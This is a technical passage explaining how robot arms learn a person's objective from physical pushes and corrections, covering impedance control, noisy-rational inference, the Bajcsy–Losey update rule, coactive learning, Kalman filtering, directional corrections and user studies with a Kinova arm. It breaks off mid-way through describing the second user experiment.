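# Inferring human preferences from behaviour during physical interaction with robots

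## What can a push on a robot say about what a person wants?

Physical human-robot interaction is contact in which a person and a robot exert force on each other, directly or through an object they are both holding. It happens wherever robot arms work within reach of people, such as in factories, physiotherapy or home kitchens. For a long time, engineers who studied it concentrated on keeping the robot safe and stable while somebody touched it. Newer research also uses the contact to learn about the person's preferences, meaning how the person wants the robot to behave, whether or not they ever express it.

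*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple case. A robot arm is moving somebody's coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table, carrying it high above the tabletop. The person beside the arm knows that the mug would break if it slipped from that height, so they push the arm down, and it gives way. When the person lets go, the robot has to select its next motion.

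### The push as a disturbance

With the usual controller, the arm goes back up. That controller is impedance control, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe as the most widespread approach in the field. The engineer Neville Hogan proposed it in 1985. Mechanical impedance is, loosely, stiffness extended to things in motion: it fixes how much force the arm returns when something displaces it. As Hogan and Buerger (2005) explain in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, the designer supplies a planned path with its timing, and the motors then imitate a spring and a damper (the sort of piston that slows a closing door) stretched between the arm and the point where the plan would have it at that moment. In its simplest form the control law is

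$$u_r = K(q_r - q) + B(\dot q_r - \dot q)$$

Here $q$ is the arm's actual joint positions, $q_r$ is the planned ones, the dots mark velocities, and $u_r$ is the torque at the motors. The stiffness $K$ sets how hard the spring pulls the arm back towards the plan, and the damping $B$ keeps the arm from bouncing. Along a single direction, with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, a steady push of 15 newtons (roughly the weight of 1.5 litres of water) holds the arm 5 centimetres off its path. When the push stops, the spring returns the arm to that path. No term in the equation changes $q_r$, so a person who wants the mug low has to keep pushing until the mug is on the table.

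An impedance-controlled arm is designed to yield when a person pushes it. Hogan and Buerger recommend impedance control partly because they are critical of "disturbance rejection", in which a machine resists every outside force. Contact forces can exceed what a robot is able to resist, and they depend on what the robot itself is doing. *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025) uses impedance control so that the arm complies when a person takes an object from it. When Losey and colleagues say that a robot treats a push as a disturbance, they mean only that the contact leaves its plan unchanged. This is also true of robots that stop, go limp or slow down when touched, since they all resume the old plan afterwards.

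This view is still useful to engineers. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) compares controllers under a repeated force of 15 newtons and scores them by how far the arm ends up from where it should be. An impedance controller with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre left a steady error of 44.66 millimetres, which careful tuning reduced to 2.63 millimetres. A controller that plans ahead did about as well, with an error of 2.73 millimetres, and adding a running estimate of the outside force cut its error by a factor of 82. Such a small error is excellent if the force comes from a snagged cable, but if it comes from the person with the mug, it means their push has very little effect.

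### The push as evidence

Bajcsy and colleagues observe that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing something wrong. The robot chose its path by maximising some objective, so if the person thinks the path is wrong, the objective was wrong too, and the robot should revise it. For example, a robot pushed to carry a mug lower should then keep it low for the rest of the way without further pushing.

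Losey and colleagues explain that to learn from a push, a robot needs a model of how likely each push is, given what the person wants. A robot that treats pushes as random disturbances in effect assigns each push the same probability whatever the person wants. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, then leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged. A downward push is evidence that the person wants the mug low only if someone who wants that is more likely to push down than someone who does not care.

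Robots of this kind still use the spring and damper to follow each revised plan. Losey and colleagues deliberately keep some resistance in the arm, because without it a person could not easily tell where the arm was heading, and so could not tell whether it needed another push.

### Writing down what the person wants

A trajectory is the path a robot follows, with its timing; the arm could carry the mug along any of countless trajectories. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as height above the table, the tilt of the mug or the length of the path. A reward function gives each trajectory a score, and in most of this work the score is a weighted sum of features:

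$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \theta_N\Phi_N(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory, $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the amount of feature $i$ along it, and $\theta_i$ is the weight on that feature. The weights together make up the objective. The person knows them, at least in the sense of acting on them, and the robot does not.

Take two paths for the mug and two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with figures invented for the purpose:

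| Path | Closeness to table | Shortness | Score with weights 0 and 1 | Score with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

A robot that starts with weights 0 and 1 scores paths only by how short they are, so it takes the high one. A person with weights 2 and 1 would prefer the low one. The robot has to discover this difference in weights, since the measurements are the same for both. Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the force the person exerts, reasoning that people would like the task done properly without having to push.

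The weighted sum predates the research on pushes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it with tasks like driving in mind, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade one thing off against another. The weighted sum is also a strong simplification. A weighted sum of height and fullness cannot express "keep the mug low, but only when it is full" unless a designer adds the combination as a separate feature. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replace the sum with a neural network that scores the robot's states directly. This removes the need for a list of features, but it also gives up weights that a person can read.

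### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

Ng and Russell's reason for inferring a reward function instead of copying people's actions was that the function is often a far more compact description of behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up this argument in a review that links the field to economics. In the mug example, a robot that copies the push lowers its path around the place where the push occurred, while one that has learned to value closeness to tables will also stay low over a second table where nobody has corrected it. Losey and colleagues compared the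 two approaches in a simulation where the person wanted coffee kept away from a laptop. The robot that re-estimated its weights was avoiding the laptop after four corrections, while the robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

Behaviour never determines a single reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed", because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the mug example, doubling all the weights leaves the best path unchanged, and setting them all to zero makes every path optimal. Early methods chose among the candidates by requiring the expert's behaviour to score higher than every alternative by a margin. That works poorly for people, who are not consistently optimal and who push robot arms clumsily.

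### The noisy-rational model

Most of the field therefore assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. In the noisy-rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, the probability of an option rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\xi_i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R(\xi_j)}}$$

The sum runs over all the options open to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better one. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and there are two motions, worth 2 and 1 to the person, like the low and high paths in the table. The person picks the better motion with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. At $\beta = 0$ they are equally likely to pick either motion, and at $\beta = 5$ they pick the better one more than 99% of the time. For a given $\beta$, the probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so at $\beta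 = 1$ a person choosing between motions worth 12 and 11 would also pick the better one about 73% of the time.

The robot uses the formula in reverse, to infer a person's weights from their choices. Suppose it considers two kinds of person equally likely. One has weights 2 and 1 and wants the mug low, and the other has weights 0 and 1 and only wants a short path. The first would choose the low path 73% of the time, and the second would still choose it 40% of the time. After one push toward the low path, the robot should put the probability that the person wants the mug low at about 65%, and after a second such push at about 77%.

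With a real push, the options are all the forces the person might have applied at that moment, and the reward of each is how well the rest of the task could go from there. A robot arm cannot compute the sum over all these forces while it is moving, so it uses an approximate update rule.

The noisy-rational formula has theoretical backing but less direct evidence. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom of choice, a theory about decisions among distinct options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that it also follows from assuming only that people come within some fixed distance of the best reward on average. But trajectories are not distinct options, because every path has endless near-copies. Bobu and colleagues tested what difference this makes by asking online participants to pick a route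 around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same map with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The noisy-rational model predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. An error of that size is hard to dismiss for robot arms, which also have many similar possible motions. Bobu and colleagues propose counting similar trajectories partly as one.

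### Four things a person can do

Jeon and colleagues argue that nearly any human reaction to a robot can be interpreted in the same way, as a choice, provided one can specify what the person chose and what the alternatives were. Even a person who switches a robot off is choosing to have it stand still rather than do what it was about to do. Four acts matter most when people and robots share a space.

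| Act | What the person does | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the whole task, often by moving the robot's arm by hand | This trajectory scores well against the others the person could have shown |
| Correction | Pushes, pulls or twists the arm during part of its motion | The changed motion scores higher than the one the robot had planned |
| Intervention | Decides, at a particular moment, to step in | The robot's behaviour had become bad enough to act on |
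| Comparison | Watches two robot behaviours and picks one | The chosen behaviour scores higher than the other |

Mehta and Losey use "preferences" to mean this last kind of ranking. This usage is common in the literature but confusing, because a comparison is only one sign of what a person prefers.

A person usually intervenes and corrects a robot in a single movement of the hand, and researchers long treated the two as one thing. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) separate them. They treat the moment the person steps in as evidence about the robot's behaviour up to that point, and the correction as evidence about what should replace the rest of the plan. They also draw only a limited conclusion from the correction, since someone who grabs an arm in mid-swing may be steering it to the nearest tolerable position rather than showing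 the robot their ideal.

The acts also differ in how much the robot must assume about the alternatives. In a comparison, the robot shows the person both options, so it knows what they are. In a demonstration or a correction, it has to assume what else the person might have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inference wrong. They use a toy example of a robot crossing a room with a rug to show what it can learn from each act. When a person chooses between two paths that both reach the goal, the robot can learn the person's preferences about the rug but not about the goal. It can learn about both from a demonstration, since the person could have led it somewhere else. A correction doesn't change where the path ends, so the robot can't learn from it how much the person values the goal.

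### What the robot has to take for granted

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that any method that infers preferences from behaviour alone must make strong assumptions about how people's wishes turn into actions. The paper's own method gets around this by gathering behaviour on some tasks where the reward is already known. The robot in the mug example relies on two such assumptions.

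One assumption is that the person acted intentionally. Losey and colleagues claim that pushes are often intentional, and informative when they are. If somebody stumbles against the arm, the bump reveals nothing about their preferences, but the noisy-rational model still treats it as a choice. Lowering $\beta$ does not fix this, because it discounts every push equally, including careful ones. The person must also have intended what the push changed, and a single push changes several things. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person who drags an arm away from a laptop and in doing so also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the push.

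The other assumption is that the robot can represent what the person cares about. Bajcsy and colleagues state that they take the relevant features as given. Suppose the person pushed the mug down because the arm was blocking their view of the window, and the robot has no feature for views. It will attribute the push to the mug's height and carry the mug low from then on. This will appear correct until the person moves to a chair where a low arm blocks their view.

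## How does a robot turn a correction into an estimate of the person's objective?

Even if the person meant the push and the robot has the right features, the robot still has to infer a set of weights for the whole task from a force that lasts a second or so. Later researchers have mostly built on or competed with one method for doing this, which Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan published in 2017 and developed further in 2018 and 2021.

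### The objective as a hidden state

Bajcsy and colleagues describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step in a world it can only partly see. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, how each action changes the state, the reward for each step, and how likely each observation is in each state. Since the agent cannot see the whole state, it assigns a probability to each possible state. Together these probabilities form its belief, which it updates after each observation.

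When a robot carries a mug, it can measure one part of the state, the arm's joint positions and velocities $x$. It cannot measure the other part, the person's weights $\theta$. The robot's actions are its motor torques $u_r$, and its observations are the torques $u_h$ that the person's hand produces at the joints. The reward at each moment is

$$r = \theta\cdot\phi(x,u_r,u_h) - \lambda\|u_h\|^2$$

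where $\phi$ is the list of feature values at that moment and $\lambda$ sets how much the person's effort counts against the robot. A push is an unusual kind of observation, because it also moves the arm and lowers the reward.

The noisy-rational model connects the push to the weights:

$$P(u_h\mid x,u_r;\theta)=\frac{e^{Q(x,\,u_r+u_h;\,\theta)}}{\int e^{Q(x,\,u_r+\tilde u_h;\,\theta)}\,d\tilde u_h}$$

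Here $Q$ is the total reward still to come if the arm moves under the combined torque now and the robot then acts optimally under the person's weights. The integral is over every push $\tilde u_h$ the person could have made.

Written like this, the problem has a best solution, but nobody can compute it for a real arm. A robot that followed it might sometimes behave oddly, such as by dipping the mug a little to see whether the person objected, or by planning on the person's help. In the most general version, the person also chooses their pushes with the robot in mind, which makes the problem a two-player game known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

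### What the robot gives up to work in real time

Losey and colleagues point out that recent solvers could not find exact solutions within a second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. The state of a seven-joint arm includes fourteen positions and velocities as well as the weights, and the arm has to respond while the person's hand is still on it. They therefore simplify the problem in three ways.

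Losey and colleagues separate estimation from control. The robot acts as though it will learn the true weights at the next time step, an approximation known as QMDP. Under this assumption, gathering information now has no value, so the robot never makes exploratory movements. It also plans as if it were alone. The researchers are satisfied with this because they do not want a robot that relies on people to move it.

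Some methods store only the most probable weights, $\hat\theta$, given the pushes so far and the robot's initial guess, instead of a probability for every possible $\theta$. This is called the maximum a posteriori estimate, and it doesn't include a measure of its own uncertainty.

Finally, they plan whole trajectories. Working out the best action for every state the arm could be in takes too long, so the robot computes a single path that scores best under its current estimate:

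$$\xi_r=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \hat\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

$\Phi(\xi)$ is the total of each feature along the path $\xi$. An impedance controller follows the path, and the robot replans from the original start of the task whenever $\hat\theta$ changes. If the plan always began at the arm's current position, the controller's spring would exert no force and the person would feel no resistance.

Losey and colleagues measured part of the effect of these simplifications in a simulation where a robot moved a cup across a plane and the person wanted it carried lower. They compared their fast method with a slow one that kept a full belief over two possible weights. They measured regret, which is the reward a robot loses by not knowing the weights from the start. When the simulated person behaved as the noisy-rational model predicts, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slow one.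 Both did far better than plain impedance control. But the slow method also separates estimation from control, so the comparison does not show how much a robot loses by never experimenting.

Losey and O'Malley, two of the method's inventors, wrote in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions* (2019) that replanning limits the method to a few features and simple tasks, because finding the best trajectory in more complex settings takes longer than a second. In their alternative, the robot has no reward function and directly adjusts the parameters of its trajectory, such as its waypoints or goal, in under a millisecond. The designer must choose the right kind of parameters, and when that choice was badly wrong, robots that did not learn at all eventually performed better.

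### From a force to an intended trajectory

To score a push directly, the robot would have to solve the rest of the task again for every set of weights it was considering. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this by first converting the push into an intended trajectory, which is a guess at the path the person would rather have seen:

$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}U_h$$

The robot's planned trajectory $\xi_r$ is a list of waypoints. The list $U_h$ has the same length and contains the person's force at the moment of the push and zeros everywhere else. The number $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix $A$ determines how the bend spreads to the waypoints before and after the push.

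If $A$ were the identity matrix, only one waypoint would move, and the path would have a spike. Losey and colleagues use a matrix that ties each waypoint to its neighbours. For example, if a path has five waypoints between fixed ends, and $A$ has 2s along its diagonal and −1s on either side, a push that lowers the middle waypoint by 6 centimetres also lowers its neighbours by 4 and the outer two by 2, so the path forms a shallow V. In 2017 the group used a different matrix, based on acceleration, which gives a rounder curve.

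The robot uses the V to work out which features the person was changing, and it plans its next path from the revised weights. It does not follow the V itself, because that would lower the mug only near the push.

### From two trajectories to new weights

With both trajectories in hand, the robot applies the noisy-rational model to paths instead of forces. The person probably intends a path that scores well, but also one that stays close to the plan, since bigger changes take more effort:

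$$P(\xi_h\mid\xi_r;\theta)\propto e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_h)-\lambda\|\xi_h-\xi_r\|^2}$$

To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to divide by a sum over every possible path. Bajcsy and colleagues use Laplace's method, which replaces such a sum with the area under a bell curve around its highest point. They put the highest point at the robot's own plan, which gives

$$P(\xi_h\mid\xi_r;\theta)\approx e^{\theta\cdot(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r))-\lambda\|\xi_h-\xi_r\|^2}$$

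They make two more assumptions. Before any pushes, the person's weights follow a bell curve around the robot's initial estimate $\hat\theta^0$, with variance $\alpha$. And once the weights are fixed, each push is independent of the others. Taking logarithms and adding up the pushes, the most probable weights are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_h^\tau)-\Phi(\xi_r^\tau)\big)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta-\hat\theta^0\|^2$$

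The penalty for effort has dropped out, because it does not depend on $\theta$. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives the update rule:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^t+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\big)$$

The robot totals each feature along the intended trajectory, subtracts the total along its own plan, and adds $\alpha$ times the difference to that feature's weight. If the intended trajectory is closer to the table, the weight on closeness goes up. Engineers usually call $\alpha$ the learning rate and tune it by hand. In the derivation, it is also the robot's uncertainty about its initial weights, so a designer who trusts those weights should set it low.

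The weak step in the derivation is Laplace's method, which assumes that the robot's plan is the highest point of the curve. That holds only if the plan is already close to the best path by the person's own weights, in which case the person would have little reason to push. One consequence is that the rule has no built-in stopping point. If the same feature difference came up ten times, the tenth would move the weights by the same amount as the first. In practice the learning stops because the robot replans, the new path suits the person better, and they stop pushing.

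### When one push changes two features

Suppose the weights start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the person pushes the mug down. The push raises closeness to the table by 0.5. It also accidentally twists the robot's wrist slightly, which lowers the mug's uprightness by 0.3.

| Feature | Change from the push | Weight if the robot updates every feature | Weight if it updates only the most-changed feature |
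|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uprightness of cup | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |

Updating every feature, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning, leaves the robot with a negative weight on uprightness. The robot therefore scores tilted cups above upright ones and will tilt the cup unless something else prevents it. If the person's second push raises uprightness by 0.3, the weight only returns to zero.

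One-at-a-time learning, which the group added in 2018, assumes that each push was meant to change a single feature. Ideally, the robot would find the weight whose increase would change its plan in the way that best matched the push, but this takes too long to compute in the middle of a movement. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that raising a weight mainly affects its own feature, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. The features have to be on comparable scales, or the choice would depend on whether the designer had measured height in metres or millimetres. The person can still teach the robot about several features by using a different push for each.

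Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in simulation, using a simulated person who wanted the cup carried closer to the table and did not care how near it came to their body. When this person made perfect corrections, the rules performed identically. The researchers then made the corrections noisy, so that the person tended to pull the cup towards their body by accident. The person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. Much of the extra work went into undoing what the all-at-once robot had wrongly learned about distance from the body.

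The reduction is about a third, but the test favours the one-at-a-time rule because the person cared about only one of the two features they were moving. The rule can also make worse errors than the one it replaces. If the twist in the example had lowered uprightness by 0.6 instead of 0.3, the robot would have learned to tilt the cup and learned nothing about the table. How often the accidental change is the larger one depends on how people handle real robot arms, and the group went on to compare the rules with human participants.

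### The same rule in coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) had already developed this update rule for systems like search engines, in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. A search engine shows a ranking, the user clicks on some results further down, and the engine infers a ranking that the user would have liked better. It then adds the features of the better ranking to its weights and subtracts the features of the one it showed. In coactive learning, as they call this, the user only has to improve on the answer they got, not supply the best one.

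Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this assumption against records of 16 students using Google. The ranking they inferred from the clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. They also proved a guarantee. Suppose every correction closes at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the gap between what the system offered and the best it could have offered. Then the average regret over $T$ rounds is at most

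$$\frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\kappa\sqrt{T}}$$

where $w_*$ is the user's true weights and $R$ is the greatest length a feature vector can have. To halve this bound, the user has to make four times as many corrections, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. If some corrections fall short of the fraction $\kappa$, the bound grows by the average shortfall divided by $\kappa$.

The proof tracks the length of the system's weight vector and its inner product with the user's true weights. The system always offers the option that scores best under its current weights, so the user's correction never scores higher than the offer under those weights. This keeps the vector's length at or below $2R\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ corrections. Each correction also raises the inner product by exactly the amount the user gained from it. Because the vector's length limits the inner product, the total gain grows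 at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average gain shrinks. If every gain is at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the offer and the user's best option, the average gap shrinks too.

In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) applied the rule to robot arms. One of their robots, Baxter, has arms that feel weightless when someone holds the wrist, so a person can move a single bad waypoint to a better place. Across 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks, their features could capture preferences like keeping heavy objects from passing over fragile ones. Their robot learned between attempts, whereas the robot of Bajcsy and colleagues changes its plan during the task. The other main difference is in the intended trajectory. If both methods took this to be the robot's plan with one waypoint moved, their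 updates would be the same.

Maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a related early method that makes the expert's demonstration score better than the alternatives by a margin. Its online version produces the same update if the robot treats the intended trajectory as a new demonstration and leaves out the term that sets the margin. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) also reaches this update, starting from a loss that counts how often the teacher disagrees with the system.

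The methods still differ in what they assume about the person. Maximum margin planning assumes the demonstration is the best possible path. Jain and colleagues tested an online version that treated every correction as ideal, and it ranked trajectories much worse than coactive learning did, apparently because it accumulated examples that contradicted each other. When people improve a path a bit at a time, treating each correction as ideal will produce such contradictions even if their preferences are consistent.

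The guarantee from coactive learning does not directly apply to the mug example. It requires the corrected path to be an improvement, but in the method of Bajcsy and colleagues the robot constructs that path itself from a force and a matrix, so a helpful push could still produce a worse trajectory. The proof also uses the full difference in features, and the one-at-a-time rule discards part of that difference.

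Wang and Fitzgerald keep the coactive assumption that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced, but they replace the weighted sum with a nonlinear value function. They fit this function to comparisons between the two motions, either as wholes or at 30 matched points, using 876 corrections from 120 people. A comparison the model already gets right counts for less and less in their formula, so repeated corrections of the same kind do not keep driving the values apart. These comparisons were particularly good for working out which goal a person had in mind.

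### Keeping track of uncertainty

A robot that keeps only its best estimate behaves as if it fully understood the person after every push. In an example from *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018), a person pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop. The push also moves the robot away from a nearby table, though the person may have been happy for it to cross the table. The robot should be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table, but the update rule cannot record the difference.

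Their solution is a Kalman filter, the standard engineering tool for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. It replaces the learning rate $\alpha$ with a matrix $K$, called the gain:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^t+K^t\big(\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\big)$$

The robot computes $K$ from a second matrix, $P$, which measures how uncertain each weight is and shrinks as the robot receives corrections. In the simplest case, with one feature that rises by the same amount as its weight and measurement noise of variance 1, the gain is $P/(P+1)$. The gain is 0.5 for a weight with variance 1 and about 0.01 for a weight with variance 0.01. If a push changes the feature by 0.5, the more uncertain weight moves by 0.25 and the less uncertain one by about 0.005.

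This restores some of what the real-time approximations discarded. During training, the robot can select the scene that should reduce its uncertainty most, because the filter can predict that reduction before the person makes any corrections. A laptop far from the robot's path is useless for this, since no small correction would change the laptop feature. Once the person has stopped correcting it, the robot can act cautiously by considering several sets of weights within one standard deviation of its estimate and planning for the worst of them. In the coffee example, this means staying off the table.

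Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only in simulation, using 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting position. Robots with the filter learned faster than a robot using the plain rule. Choosing the arrangement helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other badly. The filter assumes that people aim for their ideal path and miss it by random errors, a stronger assumption than coactive learning requires. The simulated person violated this assumption by fixing only the worst waypoint, and the filter still worked. Choosing the arrangement is less practical, since a robot cannot rearrange the furniture in the middle of a task, though it could train in virtual scenes beforehand.

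### Reading linked corrections together

The derivation also assumed that each push is independent of the others. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong end of a table. The person wants it at the other end, without the arms squeezing or stretching it, but can only push one arm at a time. They push one arm towards the goal, which deforms the bag a little, and then push the other arm to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the first push by itself will infer that the person does not mind deforming the bag.

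Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of $K$ pushes at once, with a quantity they call accumulated evidence:

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho^{\,K-k}R(\xi_h^k;\theta)-\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|u_h^k\|^2$$

Each push bends the path left by the previous one, so $\xi_h^k$ is the path after $k$ pushes. The factor $\rho$ gives earlier paths less weight, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on effort. The intermediate paths count because people will accept a slightly squashed bag for a moment but will not crush their groceries to avoid an extra push. The effort term makes an objective less likely if some of the pushes would have been pointless under it.

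As before, the probability of a sequence rises exponentially with its score. To compute this probability, the robot compares the person's sequence with the best one they could have made under each set of weights. Finding the best sequence is slow because it requires choosing both when to push and how hard, so Li and colleagues compute it in advance for a limited number of candidate sets of weights. During the task, the robot only has to score the pushes it receives.

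In a test with two real robot arms, nine people each made corrections in five episodes. The experimenters assigned the objective, and the robot had to identify it among three candidates. It was right 82.22% of the time when it considered the sequence of corrections as a whole, 53.33% when it used only the final path, and 31.11%, no better than guessing, when it treated the corrections as independent.

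The comparison is small, and the researchers chose the task because no single push could get it right. In a simpler simulated task with one robot, the final path alone did about as well as the full sequence, but a robot that waits for the final path learns too late to help with the current task. Treating pushes as independent may be good enough for a mug and a single arm, but it is a serious mistake when people have to make one thing worse to make another better.

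### Using only the direction of a correction

In all of these methods, the size of the push matters, because a harder push bends the path further and changes the weights more. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, argue that getting the size right is too hard for people. Suppose the mug is 10 centimetres too high, and the person dislikes it being too low just as much. Any push that lowers it by less than 20 centimetres is an improvement. If the mug is only 1 centimetre too high, the push has to lower it by less than 2 centimetres. So the closer the robot gets to what the person wants, the easier it is for the person to push too far and teach it the wrong thing.

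Their method uses only the direction of the correction. It assumes that

$$-\nabla J(\theta^*)\cdot a>0$$

where $J(\theta^*)$ is the cost of the robot's motion by the person's true weights, $\nabla J$ is the direction in which that cost rises fastest, and $a$ is the correction. In other words, the correction has to point at least roughly towards an improvement. Half of all possible corrections satisfy this, however close the robot already is to the right motion. The robot also has no need to construct an intended trajectory, a step that Jin and colleagues suspect of introducing errors of its own.

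The robot keeps track of the region of weights that could still be correct and uses a point near the region's centre as its current guess. Each correction defines a flat boundary through that guess, with the true weights on one side. The robot discards the other side and moves its guess to the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. With $r$ weights to learn, each correction leaves at most a fraction $1-1/r$ of the region, so with two weights, each correction removes at least half. In a simulation with four weights, this method guaranteed the researchers' target accuracy within 55 corrections.

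This guarantee covers the weights themselves, while the one from coactive learning covers only the robot's performance. In a simulated pendulum task, Jin and colleagues found that the older rule could settle on wrong weights that still produced the right motion. Such an error matters only when the robot faces a new task where the wrong weights lead to a different motion. The older rule was also sensitive to the size of the corrections. It learned slowly from small ones, and with corrections about 50% larger, its performance suddenly got worse after about 30 rounds.

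Jin and colleagues had 17 people teach a simulated robot arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated drone to fly through a gate. For the arm, people needed 3.66 corrections per successful round with the directional method and 11.21 with the older rule. For the drone, they needed 3.27 and 12.20. These numbers are far below the theoretical maximum because the robot's motion became acceptable well before its weights were exact.

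However, the participants used a keyboard, and with the older rule, they set the size of a correction by how long they held down a key. This is a much cruder way to express size than pushing an arm and feeling its resistance. The results are therefore good evidence for the directional method when people correct robots with buttons, but weaker evidence for it when they push the robot by hand. A correction in the wrong direction is also a bigger problem for the directional method, because the resulting cut permanently removes the true weights from the region, whereas under the older rule the next good correction can move the weights back. Jin and colleagues therefore let the robot average several corrections before each cut, which protects against random slips but not against a habit, such as always pulling the cup a little towards oneself.

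## Do people fare better with robots that learn from their touch?

Losey and colleagues tested their method with people in two experiments at the University of California, Berkeley. Both used a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. In the first, they compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that only used impedance control. In the second, they compared the one-at-a-time and all-at-once update rules.

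### Learning compared with impedance control

Ten people aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community took part in the first experiment. All had technical backgrounds, and none had used this arm before. Each worked with both robots, and the researchers varied which came first. The two robots used the same method, except that the impedance robot never changed its weights.

In each task, the arm had 15 seconds to carry a cup to a goal. Its mistake was to tilt the cup in one task, carry it too high in another, and pass over a laptop in the third. Before each task, the researchers showed participants the robot's planned motion and the motion they should get it to make instead, and asked them to interact with it as little as possible. Everyone did each task twice with each robot, for a total of 120 attempts.

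With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's motion was closer to the desired one. All three differences had p values below 0.0001, which means that such large differences would be very unlikely if the two robots were equally good. Participants also rated the robots on seven-point scales, where higher is better:

| What participants rated | Impedance robot | Learning robot |
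|---|---|---|
| How well it understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| How little effort it required | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| How well it collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| How easy its responses were to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences were again highly significant, but the last one was not. Answers to a separate question about whether the robot's responses were surprising also showed no clear difference. One participant said that after a hard push the learning robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. The impedance robot always returns to the same path, whereas a person can't see the learning robot's new plan until the arm starts to follow it. People improved slightly on their second attempt with the impedance robot but not with the learning robot, and Losey and colleagues suggest that the impedance robot may be easier to get used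 to.

Some of the learning robot's advantage came from the choice of comparison, since the impedance robot could not improve however often people pushed it. The experiment does show that untrained people's pushes are good enough to teach a robot something useful within 15 seconds. But each task required the robot to change only one weight, so it never had to infer which feature a push was meant to correct. The researchers also left out a robot they had tested in simulation, which only bends its path in the direction of each push.

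The p values for force, time and motion also warrant some caution, because they come from 120 attempts by only ten people, and attempts by the same person tend to be alike. This is less of a problem for the survey results, since each person gave one set of ratings per robot and the differences were still very large.

### One-at-a-time compared with all-at-once

Twelve people took part in the second experiment, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. The robot's objective now had three features: path length, distance from the table and cup orientation. In the simpler task, only the weight on distance from the table was wrong, so the robot carried the cup too high. In the harder task, all the weights were wrong, and the robot also held the cup at a bad angle.

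The researchers told participants which features the robot knew about and which update rule it was using. They did not tell them to correct one feature at a time. The results depended on the task:

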